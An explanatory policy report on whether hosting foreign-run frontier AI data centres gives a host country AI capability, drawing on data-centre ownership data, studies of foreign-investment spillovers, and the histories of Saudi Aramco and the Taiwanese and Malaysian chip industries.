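# Does hosting frontier AI data centres give the host nation frontier AI capability?

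## What hosting means and what would count as a transfer

A frontier AI data centre is a site with enough advanced chips to train the most capable AI models of its day, or to run them for a wide public. In practice that takes about 100 megawatts or more. The companies that make such models are mostly American or Chinese, but they can put their computers almost anywhere with enough electricity, and many governments want them. In Abu Dhabi, for example, an Emirati company is building a campus for American firms to use. In this report, a country hosts a frontier data centre when the centre is on its territory and a foreign firm owns, operates or rents it.

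Governments often present AI data centres as a step towards independence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, both of which treat domestic data centres as a matter of sovereignty. Some of these plans also reflect a hope that the host country will eventually learn to make AI models itself. People who worry about dangerous AI fear the same outcome. If hosting teaches a country to build models that could help someone design a weapon or break into a power grid, each new campus abroad adds to the number of states that can build them.

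### What is in the building

The chips in an AI data centre, called accelerators, carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers that make it up to improve its output. Thousands of accelerators share this job and constantly exchange results over optical links, so the slowest part limits the speed of the whole job. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), power demand jumps up and down as the chips compute and communicate in step, and above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, now a common load, operators turn to liquid cooling because air can no longer carry the heat away. A training job is also hard to move, because the chips have to stay closely synchronised. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, is easier to spread over several sites but works best near those users.

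A host may well get better at building and running all this, but the skills involved are those of power engineers, cooling specialists and network technicians.

A frontier developer also needs researchers, data, and the code that prepares the data and runs the chips. It must know how to train a model, including how to mix the data, how large to make the model, and what to do when an expensive run starts to go wrong. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A copy of the weights is enough to run or modify the model, but it doesn't record how the developer trained it. The data, code and weights may all pass through a foreign data centre as files under the developer's control. The researchers can direct a training run from another continent.

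Cruzes argues that infrastructure has become the binding constraint, and that control over models and data is of little use without the ability to build, power and cool the machines. This is a strong argument that a country needs access to a data centre, but it leaves open whether hosting one helps the country gain the other parts of frontier AI capability.

### Landlord, operator and tenant

A large data centre usually has a landlord that supplies the land, buildings and power, an operator that runs the machines, and a tenant whose computing runs on them. The tenant may be a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a local bank that rents a few racks to run a model it downloaded rather than developed. One company can fill all three roles, or each role can be filled by a company from a different country. When the roles are split between countries, knowing that a data centre is in Malaysia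 is very little help in working out what Malaysians do there.

To find out how often this happens, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated, owned, funded and equipped them. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

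| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| The host country (China not included) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| China, at home and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the investment. Among AI projects with a known operator, American firms run about three quarters by investment and domestic firms run the other quarter. Of the 775 projects, 537 (69%) involved a company or government from another country in some role. Every AI project whose processors Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs.

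These figures are rough. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest of today's AI campuses, and they include projects that existed only on paper. They use investment as a proxy for computing power, and probably undercount Chinese sites. The paper's headline estimate that foreign companies operate 53% of the investment also includes Chinese firms working inside China; without them the figure is nearer 49%. The dataset has no category for tenants, so we cannot tell from it how often the computing on a site belongs to local people. Still, the researchers began by asking whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", and even the sample they gathered that way was heavily American-run.

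For a host that wants to learn, the operator's nationality matters more than the data centre's location. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which is a matter of jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act. A host government has jurisdiction over a data centre within its borders, but it may have very little operational sovereignty if the staff who run the centre work for a foreign company.

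### Five levels of capability

"Having AI" can mean anything from a phone app to a research laboratory that leads the world. Five levels cover the range.

| Level | What people in the country can do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Send requests to a model that someone else runs | A connection and the provider's consent |
| Run | Operate a model themselves from its weights | A copy of the weights, suitable chips, competent engineers |
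| Adapt | Train existing weights further, for a language or a task | The above, plus data and some training skill |
| Build | Train a competitive model of their own from scratch | Researchers, methods, data, code and a great deal of computing |
| Lead | Make the models that others try to match | All of that, ahead of everyone else |

Running and adapting a model have become possible almost anywhere, because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. Building a competitive model is still much harder. But the ability to run and adapt models matters a lot for safety, because someone who gets hold of a dangerous model's weights can run and misuse it without knowing how to build one.

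Placing a country on this scale requires a measure of how far its models trail the best. A convenient one is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test a model has to change the code of real software projects, and in another it answers research-level physics questions. The highest score on version 5.0.1 of the index in early December 2026 is 65, for Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks it first of 74 models.

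The version number is essential. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 66 for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 gives the same model, at the same effort setting, a score of 53, and the company's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives it 49 on version 5.0. The score fell because the company had swapped in harder tests. Someone comparing September's 66 with the current 65 would think the frontier had slipped by a point, when on nearly the same tests the newer model is about 16 points ahead.

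Gaps between models also change with the version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure understated the gap because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had not yet released the weights, as open-weight. Among models that people could download that day, the best scored 32, against 58 for the leader. So in late October a country with the right machines could have run a model scoring 32 without knowing how to make one, and a national model that scored lower was behind one available for free.

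The index has limits as a measure of national models. It consists mainly of English text, so a model made for Arabic or Korean speakers may serve them better than its score suggests. Effort settings can also affect scores much more than the differences between countries do. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October, scored from 35 to 58 depending on how long its users let it work. A firm that downloads a strong foreign model and trains it a little further can easily outscore one that started from scratch, though it has shown much less skill. The score doesn't show whether a firm adapted a model or built its own, so one has to check where the weights came from.

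### How capability could pass to a host

Capability might reach a host through several channels. The most obvious is talent, when people who worked for the foreign firm join a local firm or start their own. A more abrupt channel is weight access, when someone copies the weights of a valuable model from machines within the host's borders, whether by agreement, under legal compulsion or by theft. Spillover occurs when the foreign firm's presence makes local firms more capable without anyone paying for the improvement. For example, a contractor may learn to meet a demanding customer's standards and then do better work for everyone else.

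The remaining channel is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a job and working beside others who can do it, and that documents never fully convey. The idea goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, and its best-known illustration is the sociologist Harry Collins's study of how laboratories learned to copy a new laser.

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser sends a high-voltage discharge through gas at about normal air pressure. Researchers in Quebec built the first one in the late 1960s. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the know-how spread from Quebec through American laboratories to British ones. He reported that written instructions were not enough, and that laboratories got the laser to work only after visits to or from people who already had one running, or after long and close discussion with them. Those people could not write down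 everything a newcomer needed, because they did not know which of their habits mattered.

Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The diagram allows this, but the laser fails because the long lead has too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current). Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the odd metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, and would have built one too.

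A later case suggests how long such a gap can last. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of the "quality factor" of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to AI. Much of a training method is code, which can be copied perfectly, unlike a laser builder's sense of where to put a capacitor. But judging whether a faltering training run will recover seems much more like laser building. The laser laboratories also had physicists who knew what to look for. Economists call this existing ability to recognise, learn and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". But the laboratories gained their knowledge from the people who built lasers, and a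 finished laser in a locked room next door would have taught them very little. A country whose technicians look after the cooling while a foreign company trains its models over a network is in much the same position. Any knowledge those technicians gain from the people they work with will mostly be about cooling.

### To the host, or through it

Proliferation, the spread of frontier capability to more states or groups, can happen in two ways. The host may become more capable, for example because its engineers learn enough to train a competitive model. Capability may also pass through the host to somebody else. A company from a third country might rent chips there that it could not legally import, or an intelligence service might bribe an employee to copy a model's weights.

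A host can be a source of leaks without learning anything itself, and it can learn a great deal and guard that knowledge well, so the two risks need different remedies. Checking tenants and securing server halls do little to stop an engineer from changing jobs, and limits on whom a foreign firm may hire will not reveal who is renting the machines.

### Did hosting cause it?

For any country that has hosted someone else's technology, one can ask:

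1. Did local capability rise?
2. Through which channel?
3. Would it have risen anyway?

The last question is the hardest, because capability can rise after hosting begins without hosting being the cause. Suppose a country's best model scores 15 on the index when a foreign campus opens and 30 on the same version of the index three years later. The free models on the internet will also have improved over those years, and the local team may have started from one of them. The government may have paid for both the campus's power lines and a research institute, out of the same oil revenue and for the same reasons, so the campus and the institute would have grown together even if neither helped the other. Or the foreign firm may have picked the country because it already had good engineers.

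The effect of hosting is the difference between the capability the country has now and the capability it would have had by now without the site. Nobody can observe the same country without the site, so the evidence has to be indirect. If the local laboratory was training models before the campus opened, for example, the campus did not get it started. Tracing individual careers helps even more than comparing dates, because a transfer through talent or tacit knowledge should involve particular people who worked on the foreign firm's models and then on local ones. Countries that built good models without hosting show at least that hosting is not necessary, but comparisons between countries are limited because there are only a few to compare and they differ in other ways.

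The same caution applies when local capability seems not to change. A big foreign campus can hire away engineers and use up electricity that a local laboratory would have wanted. This loss might offset the gain from what some people were learning, even if they were learning a great deal, and neither effect would be visible in the overall trend.

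## Studies of what foreign-owned firms teach their hosts

Governments have long used tax holidays and subsidised infrastructure to attract foreign factories, partly in the hope that local firms will learn from them. Economists have spent decades studying whether they do. AI data centres are too new to have a similar body of research, so the factory studies are the best available evidence on spillovers to local firms. These studies mostly measure productivity, meaning how much a firm makes from a given amount of labour, materials and machinery. This is a fairly lenient test of learning, because a firm can become more productive without gaining the ability to make anything new.

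### Competitors

The usual method is a regression on the records of thousands of local factories over several years. In simplified form it looks like this:

ln(output) = a + b × ln(inputs) + c × (foreign share of the industry) + other controls

The key number is c. If c is 0.2, a rise of 10 percentage points in the foreign share goes with about 2% more output from the same inputs. Many economists call a positive c a spillover, but the regression shows only a correlation and does not measure whether anyone learned anything.

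Aitken and Harrison (1999), in *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?*, found that a rise in the foreign-owned share of a Venezuelan industry from 0 to 10% went with a fall of as much as 2.67 percentage points in local plants' productivity. They used 43,010 yearly records from about 10,000 plants between 1976 and 1989, and let each industry have its own normal level of productivity. When they ignored the differences between industries, as earlier researchers had mostly had to, local plants looked more productive where foreigners owned more of the industry. That correlation was misleading because foreigners had been buying into industries that were already productive.

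Aitken and Harrison attributed the fall to lost customers. When a foreign rival takes some of a factory's sales, the factory has to spread its fixed costs over fewer goods, so its measured productivity drops even if it has picked up some of the rival's methods. The losses could therefore mask some learning. To look for it, they divided Venezuela into 220 districts, reasoning that a foreign plant's neighbours should learn the most while the competition for customers would be nationwide. Local plants near foreign ones did seem to gain a little. But the gain disappeared once they allowed for local electricity prices and the wages of skilled workers, because foreign firms had tended to settle where energy was cheap and the workforce was good. Counting the AI start-ups around a data centre will run into the same problem.

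The results hardly changed even with up to eight years allowed for the learning to show. Averages over longer periods are harder to interpret. According to CEPR's research review *Productivity spillovers associated with FDI mostly benefit the supplying industries*, the correlation can turn positive once the weakest local firms close. Their closure raises the average even if the surviving firms have learned nothing.

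### Suppliers

A multinational has good reason to keep its methods from its rivals, but it gains when its suppliers improve. Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, therefore argued that researchers had been looking for spillovers among competitors when they were more likely to occur among suppliers. One example is a Czech maker of aluminium castings for cars. After it won its first contract with a multinational, the customer's staff visited for two days a month to work on quality control. The Czech firm then applied the improvements to its other production lines and made fewer defective parts.

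To look for this effect across a whole economy, Javorcik needed a measure of how much each industry sells to foreign-owned customers. It starts from the foreign share of each buying industry, called Horizontal, which averages foreign ownership over the industry's firms and gives bigger firms more weight. The measure for suppliers, called Backward, is

Backward_j = Σ_k a_jk × Horizontal_k

where a_jk is the fraction of industry j's output that goes to industry k, and the sum runs over every buying industry except j itself.

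In an invented country, cooling-equipment makers sell to data centres, food factories and hospitals. A wholly foreign-owned company produces half of the data-centre industry's output, a half foreign-owned company produces a fifth, and local companies produce the rest. Horizontal for data centres is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

| Buyer | Fraction of cooling makers' output | Foreign share of buyer's industry | Product |
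|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Food factories | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Hospitals | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward | | | 0.33 |

If the foreign share of the data-centre industry rises to 0.7, Backward for the cooling makers rises by 5 percentage points, from 0.33 to 0.38.

The fractions come from national tables of who sells to whom, which don't show what the foreign firms themselves buy. Backward therefore measures the opportunity for contact between local suppliers and foreign firms. In the example, it would be 0.33 even if the foreign data centres imported all their coolers and the local makers sold only to locally owned sites.

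Javorcik applied the measure to 11,630 yearly records of Lithuanian manufacturers from 1996 to 2000. A rise of 4 percentage points in Backward was associated with about 15% more output from local suppliers, for the same inputs. Javorcik found no robust gain for the foreign firms' competitors or customers. The gain to suppliers came from projects jointly owned by foreigners and Lithuanians, while wholly foreign-owned projects had no significant effect. The reason may be that jointly owned firms are more likely to buy their inputs locally. In a World Bank survey in neighbouring Latvia, more than half of the partly foreign-owned firms did so, against 9% of the wholly foreign-owned ones.

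Later work suggests that an effect of 15% is far larger than is typical. Havranek and Irsova (2011), in *Which Foreigners Are Worth Wooing?*, collected 3,626 estimates from 57 studies covering 47 countries. They found that imprecise studies in the leading journals almost never reported losses for suppliers, although chance alone should have produced some. On average, journal articles reported gains four times as large as those in unpublished papers. Their preferred estimate, which corrects for this selection, was that a 10-percentage-point rise in foreign presence goes with about 3% higher productivity among suppliers, 0.7% among the foreign firms' customers and roughly no change among competitors. At that rate, the 4-point rise that went with 15% higher supplier productivity in Lithuania would go with an increase of little more than 1%.

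Foreign-owned firms probably make their local suppliers more productive, but the effect is usually modest and may be barely detectable at the national level. *Quantifying Productivity Gains from Foreign Investment* (Fons-Rosen, Kalemli-Ozcan and colleagues, 2013) used firm records from many countries to estimate the combined effect on firms that foreigners bought and on the local firms around them. Together, these effects contributed very little to national productivity growth.

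Many local firms may have no contact with foreign ones. Abebe, McMillan and Serafinelli (2018), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Knowledge Diffusion in Poor Locations*, surveyed Ethiopian plants about their dealings with foreign investors instead of inferring them from national tables. In their 2021 revision, a third of the plants had some link, through shared workers, supply chains or competition.

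### Workers who leave

If workers carry know-how between firms, studies that follow individual workers should show it more clearly. Norway's registers record who worked at which plant each year. Balsvik (2009), in *Is labor mobility a channel for spillovers from multinationals?*, used them to follow manufacturing workers from 1990 to 2000. About 14,400 moved from multinationals, some of them Norwegian-owned, to purely local firms. By 2000 these recruits made up only 2.7% of the local plants' workers, but 28% of the plants had at least one.

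Balsvik estimated that a recent recruit from a multinational added 27% more to a local plant's productivity than an existing worker did. People who change jobs may simply be more able or more motivated, so a better comparison is with recruits from other local firms. The recruits from multinationals had an advantage of about 20 percentage points over that group, though the difference is only marginally significant. Recruits who had spent more than three years at a multinational earned about 5% more than their new colleagues. The local firms were apparently getting more than they paid for, which makes this a spillover and not just a purchase of skilled labour.

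However, most people who left a multinational did not take its methods to a local firm. About two in three joined another multinational, as did nearly three in four university graduates. The industry they had worked in also seems to matter. Balsvik reports that an earlier study of manufacturing in Ghana, by Holger Görg and Eric Strobl, found that firms were more productive when the person running them had worked for a multinational in the same industry. Experience at a multinational in a different industry made no difference.

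### What the host already knows

A local firm also needs to be able to use what it sees. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's article *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gave this ability its usual name. They argued that a firm builds it through its own research. Absorptive capacity consists largely of related knowledge the firm already has, so it accumulates. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable even to recognise useful outside ideas.

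Eduardo Borensztein, José De Gregorio and Jong-Wha Lee looked for something similar in whole countries in *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth?* (1998). They related growth in 69 developing countries during the 1970s and 1980s to foreign investment, and let the effect vary with schooling:

growth = ... + p × investment + q × (investment × schooling)

One more unit of foreign investment then changes growth by p + q × schooling. If p is negative and q is positive, investment raises growth only in countries where schooling exceeds −p/q. For example, if p were −1 and q were 2, the threshold would be half a year of secondary schooling per adult. They found such a threshold, below which foreign investment brought no extra growth.

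Years of secondary schooling are too crude a measure of a country's ability to learn from a frontier AI developer. The country needs people who have already trained large models, or who could follow an argument about why a training run is failing. Havranek and Irsova found that spillovers are larger when foreign investors have only a slight technological lead. Frontier developers are far ahead of most would-be hosts, so this finding suggests that those hosts would learn less.

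Lithuania already had many researchers in the 1990s, with 2,031 research scientists and engineers per million people, according to World Bank figures that Javorcik quotes. South Korea had 2,139 and Malaysia had 154. This makes it harder to say whether Lithuania's local capability would have risen without foreign firms, since the countries best able to learn from such firms are often the ones most likely to manage without them.

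### Joint ventures in China

Some governments have tried to force foreign firms to transfer technology. For years China let foreign companies into certain industries only if they formed a joint venture, a new company owned jointly with a Chinese partner. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) studied all of China's international joint ventures between 1998 and 2007, about 39,000, and matched them to records of the Chinese firms involved.

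The ventures gained in productivity, exports and patents, as one would expect, since foreigners had brought them technology. The Chinese partners' separate businesses also improved. Other Chinese firms in the same industry gained on balance too, perhaps twice as much from the ventures as from wholly foreign-owned companies. These firms were competitors, the group that had lost out in Venezuela. Firms that did a lot of their own research gained the most, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument.

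It is less clear that compulsion was responsible. Foreign firms picked partners that were already large, productive and often subsidised, so some of the partners' later success would have come without them. Jiang and colleagues tried to allow for this in the version they published in 2024, *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, by comparing firms' changes after a venture began with those of other firms over the same years, and they still found gains. But they also found that spillovers to other firms in the industry grew after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and relaxed its joint-venture rules. They suggest that China's WTO commitments had made foreign technology more valuable to local firms. Much else changed in China in those years, so this doesn't prove that the compulsion was useless, but the transfer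 evidently did not depend on keeping it at full strength.

### From concession to Saudi Aramco

Saudi Arabia's oil industry shows how much a host can gain from a foreign company if it has enough time and bargaining power. In 1933 the kingdom gave an American company the exclusive right to look for and produce oil. The company, later called Aramco, trained Saudis to do its work and sent some of them to university abroad. The government bought a quarter of it in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. In 1984 Ali al-Naimi, who had joined as a boy in the 1940s, became its first Saudi president, and in 1988 the state set up Saudi Aramco to take over the business.

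In this case, hosting almost certainly raised local capability by developing talent, since the people who ended up running the company had learned the job inside it. But it took about fifty years, and the Saudi government could insist on a growing share because the oil was under its own ground, whereas a tenant in a data centre can copy its files to another country and leave.

Training went less far elsewhere in the Middle East. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" packages that technology companies now sell to governments in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. They report that oil-producing countries mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machinery, while the engineering and research stayed abroad. The British oil companies designed their training programmes to make workers more productive, not to produce experts who could run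 the industry. This left the countries dependent on foreign expertise even after they nationalised their oil.

### A data centre as customer and employer

Aitken and Harrison cite a 1977 study by Dimitri Germidis of 65 foreign subsidiaries in 12 developing countries, which found almost no transfer of technology to local competitors. Germidis's reasons included few local people in senior jobs, little movement of staff to local firms, little subcontracting, no research at the subsidiary and no incentive to share technology. A foreign-run data centre may well subcontract more, because it needs nearby contractors to pour concrete and lay cables. It would usually host no research either, because the developer's researchers can work from anywhere.

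The AI chips are the most expensive part of a data centre, and the host country can rarely make them. Local spending goes mainly to land, construction, electricity, security and maintenance. The supplier studies suggest that the firms selling these may improve, especially if the operator is demanding and has a local co-owner who knows the local suppliers. A cooling contractor that learns to keep a dense server hall running can sell that skill to the next data centre. But the operator probably doesn't know how its tenant trains its models, and has no reason to explain this to the contractor.

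The same goes for the staff who look after the power, cooling and hardware. If the Ghanaian result carries over, a technician who leaves would be valuable to a local data-centre company but of little use to a local AI laboratory, which is in effect in a different industry. Norwegian graduates' habit of moving from one multinational to another also suggests that departing staff may not join local firms. If a developer opened a research office beside its data centre, its researchers could take their experience to a local laboratory, but the developer could open the same office in a country where it has no data centre.

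Local model developers compete with the foreign tenant and face a more severe form of the problem that Aitken and Harrison described. The cost of training a model is almost entirely fixed, so a local developer that loses customers to a better foreign model has very few sales left to spread it across. Hosting adds only a little to this problem, because the foreign developer can sell its model over the internet wherever the machines are.

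Joint ownership would help a host most if the joint company did the work that the host wants to learn. In the Chinese ventures, Chinese managers and engineers helped make the product itself. A local partner that owns half of a data centre helps build and run it, but doesn't help train the models. To match the Chinese arrangement, a host would need a share in the company that trains the model, with its own people on the training team.

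Data annotators may be the suppliers who come closest to the models. AI developers pay people around the world to label images and rank translations, and this work affects how a model behaves. Yew and colleagues report that the data company Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a language of southern India. The annotators see only small tasks, so they learn little about how the whole model is made. They get the work through online platforms, so their country does not need to host a data centre. The skills taught in training courses can also be limited. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has trained more than 100,000 developers in India as part of its sovereign AI programme there, according to Yew and colleagues. They recommend asking whether such courses teach skills that apply to any company's technology or mainly how to use the vendor's own. Using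 Nvidia's model-building tools in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

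## Chip making in Taiwan and Malaysia from the 1970s

By the mid-1970s, workers in both Taiwan and Malaysia were assembling chips for foreign companies. Taiwan now makes the world's most advanced chips, while Malaysia still mainly assembles and tests chips made elsewhere. Both countries had foreign factories, so the factories alone can't explain the difference.

Chip making has several stages, and a country can host one without the others. Engineers design the circuit and turn the design into masks, which work like photographic negatives. A fabrication plant, or fab, uses the masks to build many copies of the circuit on a thin disc of silicon (a wafer), in hundreds of steps. Assembly workers cut the wafer into chips, wire up each one and seal it in a case, and testers discard those that don't work. A fab's profitability depends largely on its yield, the fraction of chips that work. In the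 1970s assembly needed many workers and much less expertise than fabrication, so it was the first stage that American companies moved to low-wage countries.

### Assembly plants in Taiwan

In the Computer History Museum's interview series *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), the engineer Ding-Hua Hu recalled that Texas Instruments set up in Taiwan in 1964 and Philips in 1966. A few local companies also tried to make semiconductors. Hu sat on the board of one, Taiwan Microdevices, and knew people at another, Fine Products Microelectronics. Both did badly. After ten years of hosting foreign chip companies, Taiwan had plenty of assembly work but no successful fab.

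People had still learned from working in the foreign plants. When Hu later needed staff for a fab, he hired from these plants as well as from the failed local firms. He thought these recruits already knew how a world-class factory ran and lacked only the semiconductor technology. Hosting the plants had given Taiwan some of the absorptive capacity it needed, but not the technology itself.

### The RCA licence

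Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese American engineer at the American electronics company RCA, proposed that Taiwan buy a complete chip-making process and learn to run it. The economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, agreed. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a new state-backed laboratory, took on the project, with Hu as project director. ITRI asked more than 30 American companies for offers.

Hu had about $12 million to spend over four years. Fairchild, a leading chip maker, wanted all of that in royalties. RCA first asked for $7.5 million and settled for about $3 million, which left most of the budget for the factory. RCA was also the only one of the last seven candidates that would train ten chip designers. The two sides signed a contract on 5 March 1976. According to ISDP (2025), a Swedish research institute, it ran for ten years and covered design, fabrication, packaging, testing and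 production management.

ITRI bought a process called CMOS from the American company RCA, with features about 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. CMOS chips use little power, so they suited the electronic watches that Taiwan hoped to supply. Ding-Yuan Yang, who led the training, told the Computer History Museum that Harris, an American company where he had previously worked, already had a more advanced 5-micron process. Morris Chang, who later founded the chip maker TSMC, estimated in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* that RCA's technology was a generation behind the best in the United States. Many American companies had refused to sell their technology or asked an impossible price. Yang thought RCA was more willing because it was short of money.

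About 36 people went to RCA, by Yang's count. Of the roughly 20 who stayed longest, the designers spent 12 months there and the engineers learning fabrication spent nine. Others went for only a week or two. The training was hands-on and took place at four RCA sites. RCA paired each trainee with an experienced "big brother", and later left the trainees to run the night shift on their own. The labour union had to give permission before they could practise on the production line, which took about a month of talks.

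Yang also told the trainees to write down everything they saw in the factory, including the paper tags and the tissue for mopping the floor. Like Collins's laser builders, RCA's own workers did not always know which details mattered.

The trainees also designed a chip of their own and took it through the whole process. The chip, a controller for high-altitude balloons intended for psychological warfare against mainland China, didn't perform well. But halfway through the process, Yang discovered that the contract left out the technology for making masks. ITRI bought that technology from another American firm and sent people to Hewlett-Packard to learn quality control, which Hu considered a weakness at RCA.

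### The pilot plant

While the trainees were in America, colleagues in Taiwan were building the plant. RCA would guarantee the plant's yield only if ITRI used the same equipment as RCA, but Taiwanese law required public tenders for large purchases. Robert Tsao, an ITRI manager, told the Computer History Museum that he avoided this requirement by buying through a government trust's New York office, and that investigators then pursued him for almost a year.

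The original agreement was for 500 wafers a week. Hu held out for 4,000 because he thought only mass production at a competitive cost would prove the team had learned an industrial technology. By the end of 1977 the plant was making chips for watches and musical greeting cards. Taiwanese companies didn't trust a research institute's products, so the first order came from a Hong Kong watchmaker who had been at university with one of the engineers.

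The plant's yield passed 70%, higher than in RCA's own factories, according to the historian Huang (2024) in *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s and the 1980s*. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts RCA's yield at 50%. Tsao's explanation is that ITRI had newer equipment and RCA had set the initial target low. Yang added that ITRI staffed its line with university graduates, some with doctorates. The yield is good evidence that the engineers had mastered the process, but not that they understood chips better than RCA did.

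### From ITRI to TSMC

ITRI had always meant to hand its technology to private companies. After a year of production, Hu calculated that the plant could earn a net profit of more than 21% and took the figures to the economics ministry. The ministry pressed local electronics firms to invest, and in 1980 they and the government set up United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). Engineers from ITRI moved to the new firm, which started with a process finer than 3.5 microns, better than the one RCA had sold. On the scale used here for AI models, Taiwan had gone from running someone else's technology to adapting it.

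Asterisk reports that ITRI also gave UMC the pilot plant. But Hu and Tsao, who ran UMC from 1982, both remembered that ITRI couldn't give the plant away because it was government property. By their account, ITRI kept making chips there, in competition with the company it had helped to start.

By the mid-1980s ITRI was developing a more advanced process, and several small design firms wanted their own fabs. The government asked Morris Chang what to do. Chang had run the chip business at Texas Instruments and became ITRI's president in 1985. He concluded that Taiwan was weak in research, design, marketing and patents, and had at best some potential in manufacturing. He proposed a company that would make only chips that other firms had designed. Others had suggested this, including Tsao and the American professor Carver Mead, but no company had yet tried to make it its whole business.

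Chang approached more than a dozen chip companies, but only Philips was interested, and it wanted half of the new company in exchange for its technology. According to Huang, ITRI showed that it had already mastered some of what Philips was offering, and got Philips to accept 27.5% and pay in cash. This suggests that what Taiwan had already learned reduced the stake it had to give up for more technology. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) began in 1987 with $145 million in capital, and the government's share was 48.3%, according to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026).

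The government's help went well beyond the shares. Tsao, who had become a rival and was not a neutral witness, told the Computer History Museum that ITRI spent five years and $100 million on a second pilot plant, then rented it to TSMC, with 500 to 600 trained staff, for about $2 million. Even so, Chang reckoned ITRI's technology had by then slipped to two and a half generations behind the leaders. RCA's training had got Taiwan started but could not keep it close to a fast-moving frontier.

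ITRI also deliberately spread its knowledge through staff turnover. It aimed for 15% of its employees to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms, according to Asterisk. By the late 1990s, around 40% of managers at companies in the neighbouring Hsinchu science park had once worked at ITRI. In Norway, by contrast, Balsvik found that most people who left a multinational went to another one. ITRI existed to train people for local firms, which a foreign company has no reason to do when those firms are its rivals.

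### Engineers who came back

Many of the people who built Taiwan's chip industry had learned their trade in the United States. *The Silicon Valley-Hsinchu Connection*, by Saxenian (2001), describes how Pan recruited a committee of Chinese engineers from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. The committee met weekly in America and visited Taiwan quarterly during the 1970s and 1980s. Its members could tell ITRI which approaches had already failed, which is probably among the most valuable things an outsider can learn about a research field.

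Few of these experts were willing to move in the 1970s. At the start, Hu found only two recruits with American experience, Yang and Chintay Shih, who both had doctorates from Princeton. Most of the others on the project were about 30 and had trained in Taiwan. More engineers and scientists returned later, with the number rising from about 200 a year in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 a year a decade later. By 1997 returnees had started almost half of the companies in the Hsinchu park. One returnee, Miin Wu, had worked at Intel and other Silicon Valley firms, and brought 30 senior engineers with him when he founded the chip maker Macronix in 1989.

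Most of the returnees came once Taiwan had a chip industry, so they shouldn't be credited with starting it. An engineer who had stayed in California told Saxenian that people like him would have been "sweeping floors" in the Taiwan of the 1970s. But the returnees probably explain much of how Taiwan caught up after 1987. The National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) notes that TSMC hired many American-trained managers. The returnees had gained their knowledge by working in foreign companies abroad, so Taiwan didn't have to host those companies to get it.

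### Penang

Malaysia took the more usual route of opening free trade zones and inviting foreign companies to set up factories. The World Bank lists eight early arrivals, nicknamed the Eight Samurai, among them Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Hitachi and Bosch. Intel's plant on the island of Penang opened in 1972 and was the company's first outside the United States. It had about 1,000 workers by 1975, according to Intel's *International Expansion for Assembly*.

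The state government tried to help knowledge spread. Its Penang Development Corporation courted the investors and planned the industry around them. The corporation had grown to almost 330 staff by 1980, according to EHM's *A Look Back at How Penang Learned to Shine*. Athukorala (2017), a study of the state, shows that linking the foreign plants with local firms was a deliberate part of the strategy. A network of local suppliers grew up, and some of them opened factories in several other countries. In 1989 Penang also opened a skills centre to train workers for the industry.

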